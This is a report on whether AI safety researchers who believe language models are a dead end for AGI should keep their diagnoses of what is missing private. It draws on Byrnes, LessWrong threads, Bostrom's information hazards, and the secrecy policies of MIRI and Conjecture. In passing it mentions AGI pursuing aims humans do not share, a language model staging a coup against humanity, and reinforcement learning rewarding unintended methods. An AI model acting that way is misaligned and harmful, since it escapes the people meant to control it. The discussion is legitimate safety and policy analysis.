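# Should researchers who think language models cannot reach AGI keep quiet about what is missing?

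## Language models, AGI and the idea of a missing ingredient

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including learning new work unaided. Large language models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems today, and researchers disagree about whether enough further work will turn them into AGI. Some hold the dead-end view, which is that language models will never become AGI because they lack something it needs. This missing ingredient is either an ability the models don't have or a mechanism that would produce that ability.

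Some people who think language models cannot reach AGI are also afraid of AGI. This puts them in an awkward position, because explaining publicly what the models lack may help someone else supply it.

### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed it text from web pages, books and computer code, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of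 tokens. Predicting the next line of a proof or a bug report takes some grasp of proofs and bugs, so learning to predict text gives the network useful abilities. To write, the model picks a token using its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Most current language models build on the transformer, a network design from 2017. For each position in the text, its central component computes how much weight to give every earlier token.

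A model trained only to predict text continues documents rather than answering questions, so developers train it further. People write or rank answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to favour the answers people prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score the attempts by checking the answer or running the code. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to write out long chains of thought before it answers.

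Engineers connect the finished model to ordinary software that lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes in files and work on a task over many steps. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while it does this. It can use any text in its current input, but it loses what it learned from that text once the text is removed, unless it saved a note or somebody trains it again. Critics often cite this inability to retain what it learns when they say what is missing.

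Scaling means improving models mainly by adding computing power, data and training to a known design. It is attractive because the gains are regular. Over a very wide range, prediction error falls along a smooth curve, roughly L = E + a / Cᵇ, where L is the average penalty, C is the computing power spent on training, E is a floor that comes from the unpredictability of text itself, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If b is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the computing power shrinks the part of the error above the floor by about 11%. That gain is small for the money spent, but it is dependable enough for companies to plan around. The curve does not show which tasks a model will be able to do at a given level of error, and this is what researchers dispute when they argue over whether language models are a dead end.

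AI has also advanced by adding things that earlier designs lacked. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), one reader recalled thinking in 2015 that neural networks could reach AGI with enough computing power, but that they lacked a flexible way of routing information according to the input. Transformers supplied it two years later. The reader reported this after the fact, so it proves little about anyone's foresight, but it does show that a diagnosis (a statement of what the missing ingredient is) can be more or less specific. "Flexible routing" only names the ingredient, while the transformer was a working design that thousands of engineers could copy.

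### Three claims that sound like one

The phrase "language models won't reach AGI" is ambiguous. Byrnes was writing about people who expect the models to stop short of transformative AI, by which he means AI that would radically change the world. Transformative AI is defined by its impact and AGI by its ability, though in this debate the two mostly coincide. Another reader objected that the phrase lumps together positions with quite different implications.

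The most modest claim is that the present design will never be AGI, however large it gets. A bolder claim is that no transformer trained on text prediction will be AGI, though one trained on other kinds of data or towards other objectives could be. The reader's remaining position ruled out transformer language models but allowed that a language model with some other architecture or training process would succeed. The full dead-end view is that no language model will reach AGI, whatever its architecture or training. This is a claim about the whole paradigm, meaning a broad class of learning algorithm as opposed to an improvement within the class.

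Anyone who accepts the paradigm claim has to accept the size claim too, but someone can accept the size claim and reject the paradigm claim. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the computing power it used for the last one, and the new model still cannot learn an unfamiliar job over a month because its parameters do not change as it works. That is decent evidence for the size claim. If a rival then found a way to keep training a language model while it works, and the model learned the job, that would remove one argument for the paradigm claim without weakening the size claim.

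Evidence against the size claim is harder to interpret. If an enlarged copy of today's models turned out to be AGI, that would refute every version of the claim. The effect of weaker evidence depends largely on why a person holds the view, and Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of reason. Some doubters have a theory of what powerful AI requires and think language models are not built to do it. Others are unimpressed by current models and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before the models get good enough. If developers find new data and the models keep improving, the second group should become less confident, but the first has no reason to, because they never thought data was the problem.

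Byrnes made the same point with chess in June 2026, when he added a note to his post regretting the word "plateau". Each new version of Stockfish, a chess program, easily beats the one before, with no sign of levelling off, yet nobody expects a chess program to take over the world. His corrected position is that language models may or may not keep improving at some things but will always be bad at certain others, which are the ones that matter. On this view, a run of better scores on programming tests is evidence against predictions of a halt to scaling but does not refute the paradigm claim.

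The comparison makes the paradigm claim look slightly stronger than it is, because the limits of chess are clear but nobody has established the limits of what a language model can learn. A prediction about "other things" is testable only to the extent that those things are specified. The claim also covers designs that no one has thought of yet. Byrnes gives low odds to the widest category of system he doubts, but he is nervous about ruling it out because it includes many possibilities that have never occurred to him.

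### Why the dead-end view is no comfort

Someone can call language models a dead end and still worry about AI, and Byrnes finds it maddening when people assume otherwise. People who fear AGI worry that it might pursue aims that humans do not share and be capable enough that nobody could stop it. This argument is older than language models and does not depend on them.

One of Byrnes's examples is Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin grants that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She disagrees only with the idea that it will happen soon and by scaling language models. Byrnes thinks she should have picked another title. He has the same complaint about Venkatesh Rao, who argued that a powerful agent would need a robot body and could not come from internet text alone. Byrnes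 replies that if Rao is right, people will sooner or later build AIs with robot bodies, and we would still need to know whether those are dangerous.

Someone who thinks language models are a dead end needs two further beliefs to conclude that AGI is still a threat. The first is that another approach can lead to AGI. Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence, and says computers will eventually be able to run brain-like algorithms as capable as any person and a hundred times faster. The second is that people will find such an approach before they know how to make it safe. Byrnes considers ten or twenty years more than enough for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that barely exist today. In 2023 he was willing to rule out transformative AI for that year and, less firmly, for the next, but he thought nobody knew what would happen after that.

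Byrnes also expects the replacement to be less safe. He wrote that he would be slightly less concerned if something like the language models of 2023 were enough for AGI. He guesses that AGI will rely on reinforcement learning far more centrally than those models did, as he believes the brain does, and he thinks that more reinforcement learning generally makes a system less safe. The usual reason for that worry is that predicting human text ties a model to things people would plausibly write, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, including methods that nobody intended. One reader asked why an unknown successor shouldn't turn out to be easier to control. Byrnes answered that he had a particular family of systems in mind, so his pessimism depends on his guess about that family. A person who holds the paradigm claim but has no opinion about what comes next has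 less reason to think the successor will be less safe than a language model, though no reason to call it safe. The difference between the two kinds of system has also shrunk since 2023, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning on language models themselves.

Someone can also hold the dead-end view and still think language models could be dangerous. Byrnes admitted that he had only recently considered whether a model might fall short of the most powerful possible AI and still be powerful enough for a successful coup against humanity. He bet against it, but not confidently enough to argue against preparing for it. Another commenter accepted all three positions the first reader had listed but still expected language models to be transformative. This commenter did not think AGI was necessarily far off, and feared that various people already know most of what it requires.

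### Information that does harm when it spreads

If people may already hold the pieces, what they say to one another matters. The term "information hazard" comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, a mistaken diagnosis of language models is not an information hazard in this sense, though it might waste people's time. Researchers who call their own idea an information hazard are therefore also saying that it is probably right.

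Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out information that is already public, which greatly helps someone who would otherwise have to search through countless possibilities. Diagnoses of what language models lack can fall into any of these categories. Working code for a missing mechanism would be close to a data hazard. The claim that the models can't learn on the job is at most an idea hazard, and critics have repeated it so often that any remaining risk comes mainly from drawing more attention to it.

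In a development hazard, another of his categories, progress in a field gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences even if no enemy is involved. This describes the feared outcome, since engineers who act on a diagnosis of what language models lack could cause harm without meaning to.

Bostrom was cataloguing information hazards, not recommending secrecy, and he left open how common or serious the harms are. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, since people who notice them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

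Bostrom's definition covers two very different situations. His father would sometimes miss an important football match because of work and avoid the news so that he could enjoy the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched the match live, could never resist dropping hints that spoiled it. The introductory forum post *What are information hazards* puts spoilers in a separate group because they risk harming only the person who learns them, and the harm comes directly from knowing. The smallpox genome, which is public, doesn't harm the people who read it, but one of them could use it to harm everybody else.

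Some forum writers adopted a separate word, "exfohazard", for information that is dangerous because it gets out. Any danger from a correct diagnosis of language models would be of this kind, since the diagnosis does not hurt the person who has it and might make them rich. But a contributor to the thread *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* defines the term as "information that should not be leaked", and anyone who calls a diagnosis an exfohazard in that sense has already decided that it should stay secret. Bostrom's definition is a better starting point for a dispute about whether to publish, because it requires only that the information pose a risk, which people can weigh against the benefits of publishing.

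If you think you know what is missing, should you say so?

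## The argument for silence, premise by premise

Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AGI safety with a focus on the algorithms of the brain, thinks he should mostly keep quiet about his own ideas. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he declined to defend the view that language models cannot reach AGI, and explained why in a footnote. He has various ideas about what powerful AI requires and where language models fall short. If the ideas are wrong, it is just as well that he doesn't spread them. If they are right, spreading them could bring transformative AI "marginally sooner", which he considers bad. He grants that spreading them would also do some good, but he thinks the harm mostly outweighs it.

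He would also like AI researchers to keep insights that could lead to transformative AI out of papers and public code, and their managers to stop basing pay, hiring and promotion on publications. He points out that researchers in almost every other private industry publish far less. He allows exceptions where publishing helps safety more than it hastens AGI. He didn't expect any of this to delay AGI by much, "maybe a bit".

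Byrnes did at least say publicly that he expects language models to fall short. In September 2025 a contributor to the forum LessWrong wondered whether even that should be kept quiet. If language models are a dead end and the companies building them refuse to believe it, the companies will keep putting their effort into the wrong design, and anyone who changes their minds brings AGI closer.

The contributor asked how much people should say, and did not claim to know. Safety researchers want to find out whether language models will ever be able to do a given task, what stops them now and how hard that obstacle is to remove, so that they know which dangers to prepare for. Developers want the same answers so that they can remove the obstacle. The contributor had already published a post about the limits of language models, partly because they assumed hardly anyone would read it, and had mixed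 feelings when readers voted it up to a score of about 400.

### The six premises

Neither writer sets the argument out in steps. Reconstructed, it has six premises.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI needs an ingredient that language models lack. | Empirical | How credible is the belief that language models are a dead end? |
| 2. The speaker has identified it. | Empirical, but hard for others to check while the speaker is silent | What researchers have withheld and why; The cost of reasons that cannot be checked |
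| 3. Developers do not know it, or do not give it priority. | Empirical | Why skeptics outside AI safety publish their diagnoses |
| 4. Saying it would move them to supply it sooner. | Empirical | ARC-AGI: a capability gap published as a prize; Reasoning models as a test of whether silence mattered; The unilateralist's curse and the limits of collective silence |
| 5. Earlier AGI is worse. | Partly empirical, partly a value judgement | When withholding a diagnosis lowers risk |
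| 6. The harm of saying it exceeds the good. | A weighing of all the rest | The cost of reasons that cannot be checked; When withholding a diagnosis lowers risk |

A disclosure speeds up AGI only if the first four premises are all true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that something is missing, a 30% chance that the speaker has found it, a 30% chance that developers are neglecting it, and a 20% chance that they would act on hearing about it, with each chance assuming that the earlier premises are true. The product is about 1.3%. If their acting on the disclosure would bring AGI six months closer, speaking would bring it closer by a little over two days on average. Someone who expects, as Byrnes does, that AGI will need little computing power once the right algorithm exists would estimate a speedup of more than six months.

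Two days may still be worth worrying about if you think AGI could kill everyone. But a disclosure that made safety research slightly more likely to succeed would matter just as much for the same reason, so the size of the danger can't settle the question by itself.

Two of the premises, that the idea is correct and that developers have neglected it, also make each other less likely. An idea that no developer takes seriously is more likely to be wrong, and one with good evidence behind it is more likely to have occurred to somebody at a large laboratory. The person with the most reason to stay silent has a correct idea that looks unpromising to experts, but many people with bad ideas believe they are in that position.

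Byrnes thinks it is worse for AGI to arrive earlier because people are extremely unprepared for it but are slowly becoming more prepared, so every extra year helps. One reader of his post was surprised by the claim that people are becoming more prepared. The reader thought much of the safety community's work had unclear value, and that some people who set out to make AI safe had drifted into making it more capable. In reply, Byrnes named recent concepts that he found clarifying, and guessed that younger AI researchers were less likely than retiring ones to mock the danger. If the reader was right, delay is worth less than Byrnes thinks.

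Others are more certain than Byrnes that publishing does more harm than good. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argues that basically all ideas about AI could be dangerous once they spread, because it is hard to know which ones will make things better, and far more people, with far greater resources, are trying to build superintelligence than to make it safe. This imbalance does mean that a published idea will reach more builders than safety researchers, but it also means that the builders need the idea less, since one more idea adds little to a crowded field and may add a lot to a small one.

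### Does it cost anything to hide a wrong idea?

In a footnote, Byrnes argues for silence whether he is right or wrong. Such an argument works only if it counts all the consequences in each case. Byrnes counts some good as well as the harm if he is right, but he counts no downside to silence if he is wrong.

Silence makes mistakes harder to catch, because publishing an idea is one of the main ways to find out that it is wrong. A researcher with a mistaken theory of what language models lack may spend years preparing for the wrong kind of AI when a critic could have spotted the error in a week. The harm is greater if other people adopt the conclusion without seeing the reasons. Byrnes guards against this by telling readers that he is stating his opinions without justifying them and isn't trying to convert anyone. Still, such beliefs affect which systems he thinks are worth making safe.

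For comparison, Thane Ruthenis, who also expects AGI to be deadly by default, published his version of the dead-end view in March 2025 as *A Bear Case*. He argued that no known way of improving AI is enough to reach AGI. He predicted, for example, that reinforcement learning would turn language models into reliable tools for some fixed tasks, but that they would fail outside them. He conceded that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might not hold. Because he had published his theory, readers could ask what else would change his mind and dispute his answers. One complained that the answers, such as a model solving a Pokémon game at the first attempt, amounted to waiting until AGI had already arrived, and another defended the list.

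People can also be wrong about which ideas are dangerous. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* now opens with a note in which its author partly withdraws the post. The author had been too new to the field to judge how hazardous research might be, and so determined never to advance capabilities, even very indirectly, that the caution held back their own work. This is one beginner's experience, and Byrnes is not a beginner. But a rule of silence applies to whatever people believe is dangerous, so it also holds back some people whose ideas would have hurt nobody.

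If earlier AGI is worse, as the argument assumes, then a mistaken diagnosis does some good when it leads developers to a dead end. Keeping quiet about a wrong theory therefore has a downside, because it gives up that benefit. This doesn't justify publishing errors deliberately, since they would also mislead safety researchers.

Byrnes may still have chosen well. He can't publish only his wrong ideas, because he doesn't know which ones they are. He has to weigh the value of being corrected, times the chance that he is wrong, against the harm of helping developers, times the chance that he is right. Showing the ideas to a few trusted critics would get him some of the correction at less risk. But the whole case for silence then depends on his remark that the harm mostly outweighs the benefits, and he gives no reasons for it in the footnote.

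### Would developers learn anything?

The LessWrong contributor also set out an extreme form of the opposing position. On this view, the companies trying to build AGI have billions of dollars, world-class researchers and unpublished work well ahead of anything public. They have already tested any idea an outsider can think of, or given it to a full-time team. Outsiders' speculations are also probably wrong, and hardly anyone will read them. So posting them does no harm, and open discussion is the best way for safety researchers to understand what they are dealing with.

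The contributor replied that it makes no sense to post something because you expect it to be wrong or ignored. On this view, the case to consider is the one where the post is right and somebody acts on it, because only then does it matter. This overlooks that a wrong idea may be worth posting for the corrections, and that the people who act on a right one need not be developers. Engineers tend to ignore theory until somebody demonstrates that it works, whereas safety researchers may want it long before then. On the other hand, obscurity gives little protection against the few developers already trying to build an unfashionable kind of AI, because they know which piece they are stuck on and will search for it in places most engineers never look.

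A company with a great deal of money may still not have considered everything properly. A large organisation can pursue only so many lines of research at full strength, and its staff come to agree on which directions are promising and which are embarrassing. Specialists focus too narrowly, and researchers across whole fields pursue whatever is popular or easy to publish. The contributor conceded that developers have certainly heard that language models may lack long-term memory, but said they have also heard dozens of similar worries. One more good argument is unlikely to persuade anyone, but it might move a researcher very slightly in the right direction, and enough such arguments could change what a laboratory works on. The contributor suspected that this may already have happened with "agency" and "continual learning" (continuing to learn while in use), after people on Twitter settled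 on them as the main obstacles.

This is the best answer to the claim that developers already know everything, because it requires only that they have the wrong priorities. But it also reduces the harm that any one speaker can do. If a thousand people are nudging developers, each is responsible for about a thousandth of the result, and if one falls silent, the other 999 continue. The nudges also push in different directions. If commentators press twenty different diagnoses on a laboratory and one is correct, the other nineteen are distractions. Public discussion speeds up progress only to the extent that it favours the correct diagnosis, and the contributor admitted that fashion can distort it too.

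Byrnes thinks good ideas can go unnoticed, and gives a historical example. In the comments under his post, he pointed out that Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for combining uncertain evidence across a network, in 1982, and asked why nobody had published it in 1962 or 1922. A reader suggested that there was little point before computers, because people could hardly test or use it. Byrnes replied that a 1960s mainframe could have run it, and compared it with the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into frequencies. The modern version dates from 1965, but people had the gist of it in 1942 and 1932, and Gauss had the basic idea in 1805.

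The Fourier case fits the argument for silence rather well, since it shows that people can have an idea for a long time before it catches on. We can't infer much from either case about how long an idea would stay neglected today, when far more people are looking. Another reader of Byrnes's post doubted that there would be one decisive idea to find. This reader thought deep learning had advanced through many small improvements, such as better ways to initialize networks or adjust them during training, and that AI modelled on the brain might well do the same. If so, a single diagnosis can bring AGI forward only slightly.

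The contributor's most ambitious argument is that people who oppose faster progress in AI may have good ideas about how to build it. They think the companies are making a mistake, so they must believe they understand something about AI that the companies do not. If they do understand it better, they should sometimes have better ideas about how to build it, or at least different good ones. Anyone who trusts their own judgement about the danger should therefore take seriously the possibility that they could help build AI.

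The weak point is the inference that someone who understands why AI is dangerous also understands how to build it. An inspector can see that a bridge will fall down without knowing how to build a longer one. Critics and AI companies may not even disagree about how AI works, since a company's leaders can share the critics' fear and carry on because they expect a competitor to build it anyway. The critics would then be right that the company is making a mistake without knowing anything about AI that its engineers don't. The inference is stronger for someone like Byrnes, whose fears and ideas about capabilities both draw on the study of the brain.

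Finally, the reader who acts on an old post might not be human. The contributor imagined a language model in 2027 that can take in a billion tokens at once and is told to search for good ideas that everyone has overlooked. It could easily find a post that no engineer ever opened. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses a similar worry about describing new ways AI might do harm, because public posts end up in the text developers use to train their models. The same post acknowledges that moving such discussions to private channels has drawbacks. Researchers outside the leading organisations would know less about the risks those organisations take most seriously, and forums would be less able to pool what many people know.

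The worry that a model will find the missing idea in old posts fits poorly with the view that language models are a dead end. A model that could pick the one correct theory out of millions of posts, and recognise it as correct, might not need the post. In 2023, one of Byrnes's readers made a related point: language models would level off, but an automated process that tried millions of ideas while working through all the published papers and code would probably stumble on the necessary changes. Silence gains very little if such a process would find them anyway. If the process depends on what people have published, silence deprives it of material, but only where nobody else has published the same thing.

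### Four levels of disclosure

So far, this report has used "saying it" for everything from expressing vague doubt to giving a detailed design. It helps to separate four levels, using a public complaint about language models as the example.

1. A bare claim: "Language models will not get there."
2. A named lack: "They have no long-term memory."
3. A proposed mechanism: an account of how a system could retain what it learns and use it later, and of why existing methods fall short.
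4. A working design: code or instructions complete enough for another team to build the system and confirm that it remembers.

A research manager who believes the bare claim that language models cannot reach AGI knows to stop putting everything into larger models, but not what to do instead. That could still matter a great deal if the manager controls a large budget. But the manager would be hard to convince, because the claim comes with no reasons and many people have made it before.

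The phrase "long-term memory" is enough for the manager to know where to look. But the lack of it was already a familiar complaint by the time one reader of Ruthenis's predictions likened a language model to a human genius with severe amnesia who also has trouble staying on task. The phrase is also too vague to establish what would count as solving the problem. A program that saves notes to a file gives a model a kind of memory, and so would a method that changed the model's parameters as it worked. A developer could improve the note-saving program, announce that its models now have long-term memory, and be no nearer to AGI.

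A developer who has a proposed mechanism no longer has to guess what kind of solution to try, though plenty of work remains and the proposal may fail at the first experiment. Developers are less likely to have heard of a specific proposal than a familiar label, so they can learn more from it. The proposal is also more likely to be wrong, because each added detail could be mistaken. A working design removes most of that doubt. Other teams can copy it, and its results will persuade people who would never have read the theory.

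More detailed disclosures can do more good as well as more harm. A safety researcher who hears only that language models won't reach AGI can do little except avoid betting everything on them, but one who learns the mechanism could start to work out how a system that uses it might go wrong. Each step down the list therefore doesn't necessarily have a worse balance of benefit and harm than the one before. The levels also don't account for how convincing the speaker is. A bare claim backed by a striking demonstration of failure might redirect more money than a detailed mechanism in a post that nobody reads, which is why the LessWrong contributor worried about arguing the claim too well.

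Byrnes himself has gone beyond the first level. He named one missing piece in his public guess about reinforcement learning. He named another, flexible planning at several levels of detail, in the comments under his post, where he said that people do it well and that nobody had got it to work properly in AI. He added that reinforcement learning was only one of many deficiencies he had in mind, and left the others out.

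Leake's warning applies to every level on the list. The LessWrong contributor was sure only that the extreme case, publishing a detailed blueprint for AGI to win an argument, would do more harm than good, and asked readers for the most concrete statement that would still be all right to post.

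## What researchers have withheld and why

Safety researchers were already withholding results before language models became the leading candidate for AGI. Most of them did so because they feared their own research might accidentally help developers. Keeping quiet about what language models lack is a narrower and more recent practice, and only a few individuals have said they do it.

### Secrecy about research in general

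The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, first tried to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because it assumed that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. It dropped that assumption around 2003 and turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In 2018 it adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default" and stopped publishing most of its results (MIRI, 2018). Under this policy, results stayed inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

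The policy concerned MIRI's search for a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains neural networks, and not the limits of language models. MIRI wanted a method that people could understand and direct. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, feared that the theory behind it might also help people build AGI, and explained why with two analogies. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so people can see how large a rounding error could be, but it makes no computation faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to invent the machine learning that can. Soares thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they turned out like interval arithmetic, but that doing so might cause harm if they turned out like probability theory. He also thought it very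 hard to tell in advance what an insight would lead to.

He added that this danger would matter less if deep learning was already very close to AGI, because a new theory would come too late to affect how AGI was built. The worry is therefore greatest for those who think current methods are missing something. MIRI did not claim to know what was missing, but its reasoning also applies to people who say they know what language models lack.

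Several of MIRI's reasons for withholding research had little to do with danger. Soares thought outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas, much as most scientists could skip Faraday's notebooks and wait for Maxwell's equations, and writing the ideas up took time away from research. A researcher who expects to publish may also shy away from an idea before knowing whether it is dangerous. Under the new policy, colleagues could discuss the idea first and assess the danger only if they wanted to release it. When MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, researchers reported that they could think more freely. These reports came from people inside the institute and don't show that the resulting ideas were any better.

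MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, get criticism and work with outsiders on the same problems. Soares called these drawbacks substantial but expected faster research to make up for them. In December 2020 he wrote that the research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI supported some of the work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. By 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research, and regarded candour about its views as a good default. Some MIRI staff had also come to believe, because of OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that dangerous AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. If so, MIRI's hidden theory would be less dangerous to release, by Soares's 2018 reasoning.

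The failure doesn't show whether the secrecy was a mistake. The problem may have been too hard for anyone, and outside critics might have had nothing useful to add. But they might also have spotted the trouble two years earlier. Someone who hasn't seen the results can't tell which is true, or whether a developer would have wanted the results.

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, had a more immediate worry, because it expected some of its staff to discover ways of making AI more capable while studying how to make it safe. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), on which Byrnes and other outside researchers gave feedback, sorted projects into secret, private and public. Only people on a written list were allowed to know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private project within certain groups, such as the company or another safety organisation, and a public project with anybody.

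A calculation motivated the lists. If n people each independently keep a secret with probability p, the probability that all of them keep it is pⁿ. For 30 people who are each 99% reliable, that is 74%. It falls to 21% if they are each 95% reliable and to 4% if they are each 90% reliable. With a list of only five people who are each 95% reliable, the chance that all of them keep the secret is 77%.

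The rules made it easier to keep a project secret than to make it public. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the chief executive, Connor Leahy, had to justify a refusal. A project could be made public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior staff, would lose their job.

Conjecture gave five examples of information it presumed to be hazardous, all concerning faster training. They included code, techniques and theories, and even Conjecture's interest in a technique somebody else had already published, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique. None of the examples was a statement of what language models lack. But Conjecture also told staff in the policy to treat any new technical or conceptual project as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities, and a serious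 attempt to identify what language models lack would surely qualify.

Readers mostly questioned the procedure. One warned that waiting for outside advisers could make a decision take months instead of days, and that a chief executive who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another pointed out that it became harder to loosen the restrictions on a secret as more people learned it, because all of them had to agree. A third asked what to do when convincing a friend that AGI is near would mean discussing what AI can do. A more basic complaint was that the policy specifies who decides whether an idea is dangerous but, apart from the five examples, not how to decide.

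Conjecture did recognise that silence has a drawback, because it thought that 99% of ideas are valuable only because people share them. Tamsin Leake made much less allowance for this in a 2024 appeal. Leake wanted ideas about AI kept to private conversations between trusted alignment researchers unless publishing them would help safety more than capabilities. Leake applied this test however small the harm, and even to ideas that were already public, because few researchers give every known idea the attention it deserves, and a reminder might send them back to it. Leake made an exception for research on what aims an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those aims.

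Leo Gao, who had also given feedback on Conjecture's policy, replied that Leake overrated ideas. He argued that researchers have far more ideas than they can test and are busy promoting their own. In his view, the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct, and people rarely believe that someone else's idea is correct without strong experimental evidence. He and others also thought that fear of speaking was harming safety researchers' thinking.

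Another reply estimated the tradeoff. If ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and all are equally good, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by about 10%. The ideas safety researchers give away by accident should speed it up by much less. If an end to publishing halved the speed of safety research, as the reply supposed, silence would slow safety work far more than capabilities work.

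The 50% is invented, but the conclusion would hold with a much smaller figure. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that safety researchers help developers less by accident than they would by trying. One objector offered reinforcement learning from human feedback as a counterexample. Safety research helped develop this method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and OpenAI used it to turn a strange text predictor into a useful product. The calculation's author was sceptical of the example. But if the example is sound, one such result could outweigh a great many harmless papers, and an average would not show that.

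Leake admitted that no system existed for sharing research privately, and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. One reader doubted that such a system would ever exist, because any community large enough to compete with the AI companies would also be large enough to attract spies. Another asked how newcomers could establish themselves as researchers without publishing.

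### Silence about the missing ingredient

Byrnes withholds his ideas about what language models lack. At least two people who commented on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* said they were holding something back too.

One was the commenter who accepted all three versions of the claim that language models won't reach AGI. Like Byrnes, this commenter didn't want to say much about why even a different architecture or training process would not be enough, but did say that the answer was not too different from systems already in use, and that it didn't require a return to the hand-written rules of early AI or an understanding of consciousness. The other, the reader who had looked for flexible routing in 2015, wrote that transformers running on graphics chips greatly speed up training but not the generation of new experience, and that this explains much of what GPT-4 lacks. This reader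 said further details were "probably not best discussed in public".

Both hinted at what they withheld. The first advised anyone looking for the missing ingredient to stay close to existing designs, and the second named a bottleneck. Neither gave enough detail for a critic to check the claim. A hint like this may help a developer slightly if it is right, but do almost nothing for a safety researcher who wants to know whether to believe it.

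Others who hold the dead-end view, or take it seriously, have been more open. The LessWrong contributor considered the danger while writing the post that later scored about 400, but decided that publishing it was probably all right. Ruthenis published his full argument in 2025, although in December 2023 he had proposed a strict rule about other people's ideas. He thought that anyone who had learned something only from other alignment researchers should not repeat it if any of those researchers would consider it dangerous, even if the person repeating it disagreed. One reader thought this was a terrible policy and asked why, if Alice tells you about her research and Bob thinks it is dangerous, Bob should decide whether you can mention it.

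Byrnes asks other AI researchers to keep such insights out of papers and public code because he thinks that, with better algorithms, GPT-4's level of computing power, or much less, would be plenty for AGI. He bases this on his estimate that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip. If he is right, slowing the discovery of algorithms matters more than slowing the growth of models.

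In 2023, campaigners were demanding a pause in training larger models. Byrnes thought a pause would probably be counterproductive if AGI has to come from something other than language models, because researchers who could not compete on size would compete on algorithms instead. A reader objected that better language models would speed up all research, including the search for their successor. Byrnes accepted this as one consideration among many, but at the time he expected AI assistants to matter about as much as other programming tools. He was not very confident in his overall judgement.

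The appeal relies on winning researchers over and asking them politely to change their habits. He expected it to gain little time, but said he had no better ideas. Many of the people he was addressing don't share his premise that earlier AGI is worse, and he thinks they see it as a benefit.

### Where Byrnes draws the line

Byrnes nevertheless publishes a great deal. He first published his long series on brain-like AGI in early 2022, before he wrote the footnote about keeping quiet, and he revised the series in 2026. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* says the series aims to take readers with no background to the unsolved problems of making brain-like AGI safe.

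Byrnes argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards that ultimately give rise to every human desire. Engineers who build something similar will have to write a reward function, the code that defines what is good or bad for the AI. Nobody knows how to write one that makes the AI care whether people live or die. He doesn't expect good motives to appear on their own. If the reward in MuZero, a program that learns to play games, were set to zero, it would make random moves forever and never develop a concern for justice.

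Byrnes officially treats language models as off-topic in the series, but he says a good deal about their limits in the revised version. He thinks they are far from being able to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He also thinks billions of them working for thousands of years could not invent language unless their training data already contained it. His reason is that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, which makes them fairly good at following instructions in a common-sense way but stops them from working things out far beyond what humans already know, the way human societies do.

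He is just as open about the alternative. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he wrote that human intelligence comes from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than language models, and that somebody will eventually work it out or reinvent it.

A developer who read all this would know which part of the brain to study, what family of algorithms to look for and why Byrnes thinks imitation is not enough. That is much more than the bare claim that language models will fall short. The developer would still not know how the algorithm works. Byrnes says nobody knows this today, but readers can't tell from his published work how much of it he thinks he has guessed.

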